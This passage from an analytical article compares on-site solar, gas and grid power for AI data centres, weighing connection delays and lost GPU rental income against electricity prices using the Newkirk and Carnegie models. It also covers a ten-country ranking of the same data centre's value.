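| 3 years | 67 cents |
| 4 years | 95 cents |
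| 5 years | $1.25 |

Each extra year of delay adds 25 to 30 cents, several times the usual price of grid electricity. In West Texas, DC solar at 27 cents comes to about 70 cents after a two-year wait, while grid power at 6 cents comes to about $1.01 after four years. DC wiring saves 6 cents there, but about three months of delay would cancel that saving. A developer who expected DC equipment to delay the project longer than that would do better with AC.

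Newkirk and colleagues ran the full calculation for 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The grid was usually cheapest before they counted the cost of delay. Once they counted it, DC solar was cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. The grid remained cheapest in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where power is cheap and a connection takes three years, and in Maine, which has little sun but the shortest connection times.

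Gas was the cheapest option in almost no locations, because a gas plant took four years to build and because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too. When Newkirk and colleagues cut the build time to three years, gas became the cheapest option in 35% of locations, mostly in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest. Solar's share fell to about 55% and the grid's to 9%.

The second-cheapest option was within 1 cent of the cheapest in only 3.5% of locations. This makes the results look more certain than they are, because changing the build time by one month moves the cost by about 2 cents.

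### Real waits for the grid and for gas

Newkirk and colleagues estimate the wait for a grid connection from the median time that power plants in each region took to go from connection request to operation. Data centres go through a separate process, so their waits can be shorter or longer. The IEA, as cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, puts the typical US wait for a data centre at one to three years, while JLL puts the average at four.

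In West Texas, solar at 27 cents is a better option than grid power at 6 cents only if a grid connection takes longer than about two years and ten months. If most waits are at the lower end of the IEA's range, grid power is the better option in many places where the model's results favour solar. In Northern Virginia, a seven-year wait would make the case for on-site power much stronger than it is in the model.

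The model also leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, but this matters less. At the $1.2 million per megawatt that one cooperative reported for Dominion's area, upgrades for this site would add about 2 cents per kWh.

The assumption that a gas plant takes four years looks more doubtful. It may be right for large turbines, but many developers use small units and have power much sooner. If a gas plant started running after 18 months, the wait would add only about 31 cents per kWh. Even if the gas plant's energy cost 30 cents per kWh, solar would need to cost less than about 18 cents to compete, which is close to the lowest solar cost anywhere in the country. If developers can get small gas units and permits, gas would probably beat solar on cost almost everywhere. The 85% figure is better evidence for getting power quickly than for choosing solar.

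The comparison also assumes that a site keeps the same source of power for its whole life. A developer who rents turbines for two years and then joins the grid pays the high price only for those two years. A flexible connection could be better still. If it arrived in two years, supplied power at 6 cents and cut the site off 1% of the time, the speed-adjusted cost would be about 51 cents, well below the 70 cents for solar in West Texas.

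### If rental prices fall

Newkirk and colleagues calculate the GPU rental price at which solar and the grid would cost the same. The median across all locations is $1.61 per GPU-hour, a third below the $2.40 they assume. If rental prices fell to $1.61, solar would be cheaper than the grid in only about half of the country. The break-even price is under $1.00 in some sunny places and over $4.00 in some cloudy ones.

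If the assumed price were halved to $1.20, each extra year of waiting would add about 12 to 15 cents. Solar in West Texas would then beat 6-cent grid power only if the grid connection took more than about three years and eight months.

A developer waiting for power today would probably install newer chips, which earn more, although prices for a given chip tend to fall as better ones arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume an initial price of $10 an hour for a GB200 chip, or about $4 per H100e, based on online prices in May 2026. They also assume that customers pay for 70% of the hours, so average revenue is about $2.80 an hour per H100e, slightly more than the price for the H100.

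### If the chips don't sit idle

Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that no sensible operator buys 100,000 chips and stores them for four years. They are right that the starting date for counting lost compute hardly affects the ranking of the options, because every option loses the same amount until the fastest one is ready. But after that date they count the full rental price as a loss, even though a company that buys its chips a year later also avoids a year of ownership costs.

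That saving could be large. Epoch AI puts the total yearly cost of a site with GB200 racks at $8.5 million per megawatt of IT power, or about 79 cents an hour per H100e. If the company avoided all of that cost during a delay, an hour of lost computing would cost it about $1.60 instead of $2.40. That is almost exactly the median break-even price, so solar and the grid would be about equally good at a typical location. In practice the company can't avoid all of the cost, because it may already have paid for land and buildings.

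A company with spare power at another site loses even less, because it can install the chips there and earn most of the rent. The delay then costs little more than the return on an unfinished building, and the price of electricity matters much more. A company whose chips arrive on a fixed schedule and can't be installed elsewhere loses the full rent, so the original calculation is about right for it.

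A shortage of chips would also reduce the value of early power. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* notes that projected growth in electricity demand far outstrips the supply of chips. If a company can't get enough chips to fill its sites, opening one sooner does not increase its total computing capacity.

### Carnegie's model of delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use a financial model of a 100 MW data centre with GB200 chips that covers 12 years and includes an estimate of the site's value at the end of that period. In the model, a delay postpones both the income and the purchase of the chips, and both are discounted at about 6% a year after inflation. The model averages the results for a site that waits for the grid and a site that uses gas until the grid is ready.

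The US site is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table gives the loss from a single change:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Gas turbines cost twice as much (only at sites that use them) | $168 million |

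The one-year figure may be a little low. The model works in whole years, so a slightly longer delay can push chip purchases into the next year and appear to save money. This is why a one-year delay costs much less than two six-month delays. The 18-month figure works out to about $585 million a year.

The two models give very different costs for waiting. Carnegie's site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, which implies about 39,000 chips, or nearly 100,000 H100e. The site that Newkirk and colleagues describe has about the same computing capacity, and a year's delay there costs $2.1 billion in lost rent before discounting. Carnegie's figure for the cost of delay is about a quarter of that, mainly because its site spends no money on chips until they are needed.

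The Carnegie model starts from an electricity price of 7.5 cents per kWh, so a year's delay is as harmful as raising the price by about 9 cents. Newkirk and colleagues put the figure at 25 cents or more. This difference could reverse the choice between solar and the grid. Solar in West Texas costs about 21 cents more than 6-cent grid power. To be worth the extra cost, it has to be ready about ten months before a grid connection if each year saved is worth 25 cents, but more than two years before if each year is worth 9 cents. Few grid connections outside the most crowded areas take that much longer than a solar plant.

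Carnegie's figure is probably closer for a large technology company that can time its purchases. The higher figure suits a company that already has the chips, or one that would lose customers to a faster competitor. Neither model quantifies that competitive loss, though Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue it can be substantial for a company developing its own AI models.

### Delay against the price of electricity

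Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that delay is by far the most important of the outside factors they examined, but their figures support a weaker claim. A year's delay costs only 23% more than doubling the electricity price, and prices vary by more than a factor of two. Paying south-eastern California's 18.5 cents instead of 7.5 cents would add about $650 million, more than the cost of a year's delay. British industrial prices are about three times the American level, and paying them would add about $880 million, as much as an 18-month delay.

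The same calculation gives a rough value for cheap Chinese power. China isn't in the model, but halving a price of 7.5 cents would save an American site about $220 million, roughly the cost of a five-month delay. A site with less efficient chips would have a larger electricity bill, so price would matter more there.

Demand for computing matters more than either. A 5% rise in income increases the site's value by about 8.5%, or $850 million. That is well over the cost of a year's delay, and nobody can forecast rental prices over 12 years to within 5%.

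### Carnegie's country comparison

The model ranks ten countries by how much the same data centre would be worth in each. The United Arab Emirates comes first, about 3.5% ahead of the United States, which is followed by Finland, Canada and India. Germany is last. The order largely follows the time from project approval to first operation, which is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

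Taking a year longer to finish would drop the United States to fifth in the ranking, and finishing nine months sooner would put it first. The baseline for the United Arab Emirates leaves out the war with Iran. With a six-month delay, higher shipping costs and war insurance, a site there would be worth 1.7% less than an American one, or 7.8% less in a longer war.

The times are rough estimates. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started from Epoch AI's records, in which sites with on-site power took an average of 13 months and grid-connected sites took 25. They raised these to 18 and 30 months because recent queues are longer and the records may over-represent unusually fast projects. The US figure of 24 months is the average of 18 and 30. They had fewer examples for other countries, and the 39-month estimate for India's grid relies heavily on two projects by one company.

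The model measures time only from the point when a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of power. Much of the wait for a grid connection can come before that point, so the model probably understates the disadvantage of countries with long queues. It also assumes that income is the same everywhere, although cloud computing prices in South Korea were 23% higher than elsewhere in January 2026. If that difference lasted, it could outweigh South Korea's slower construction.
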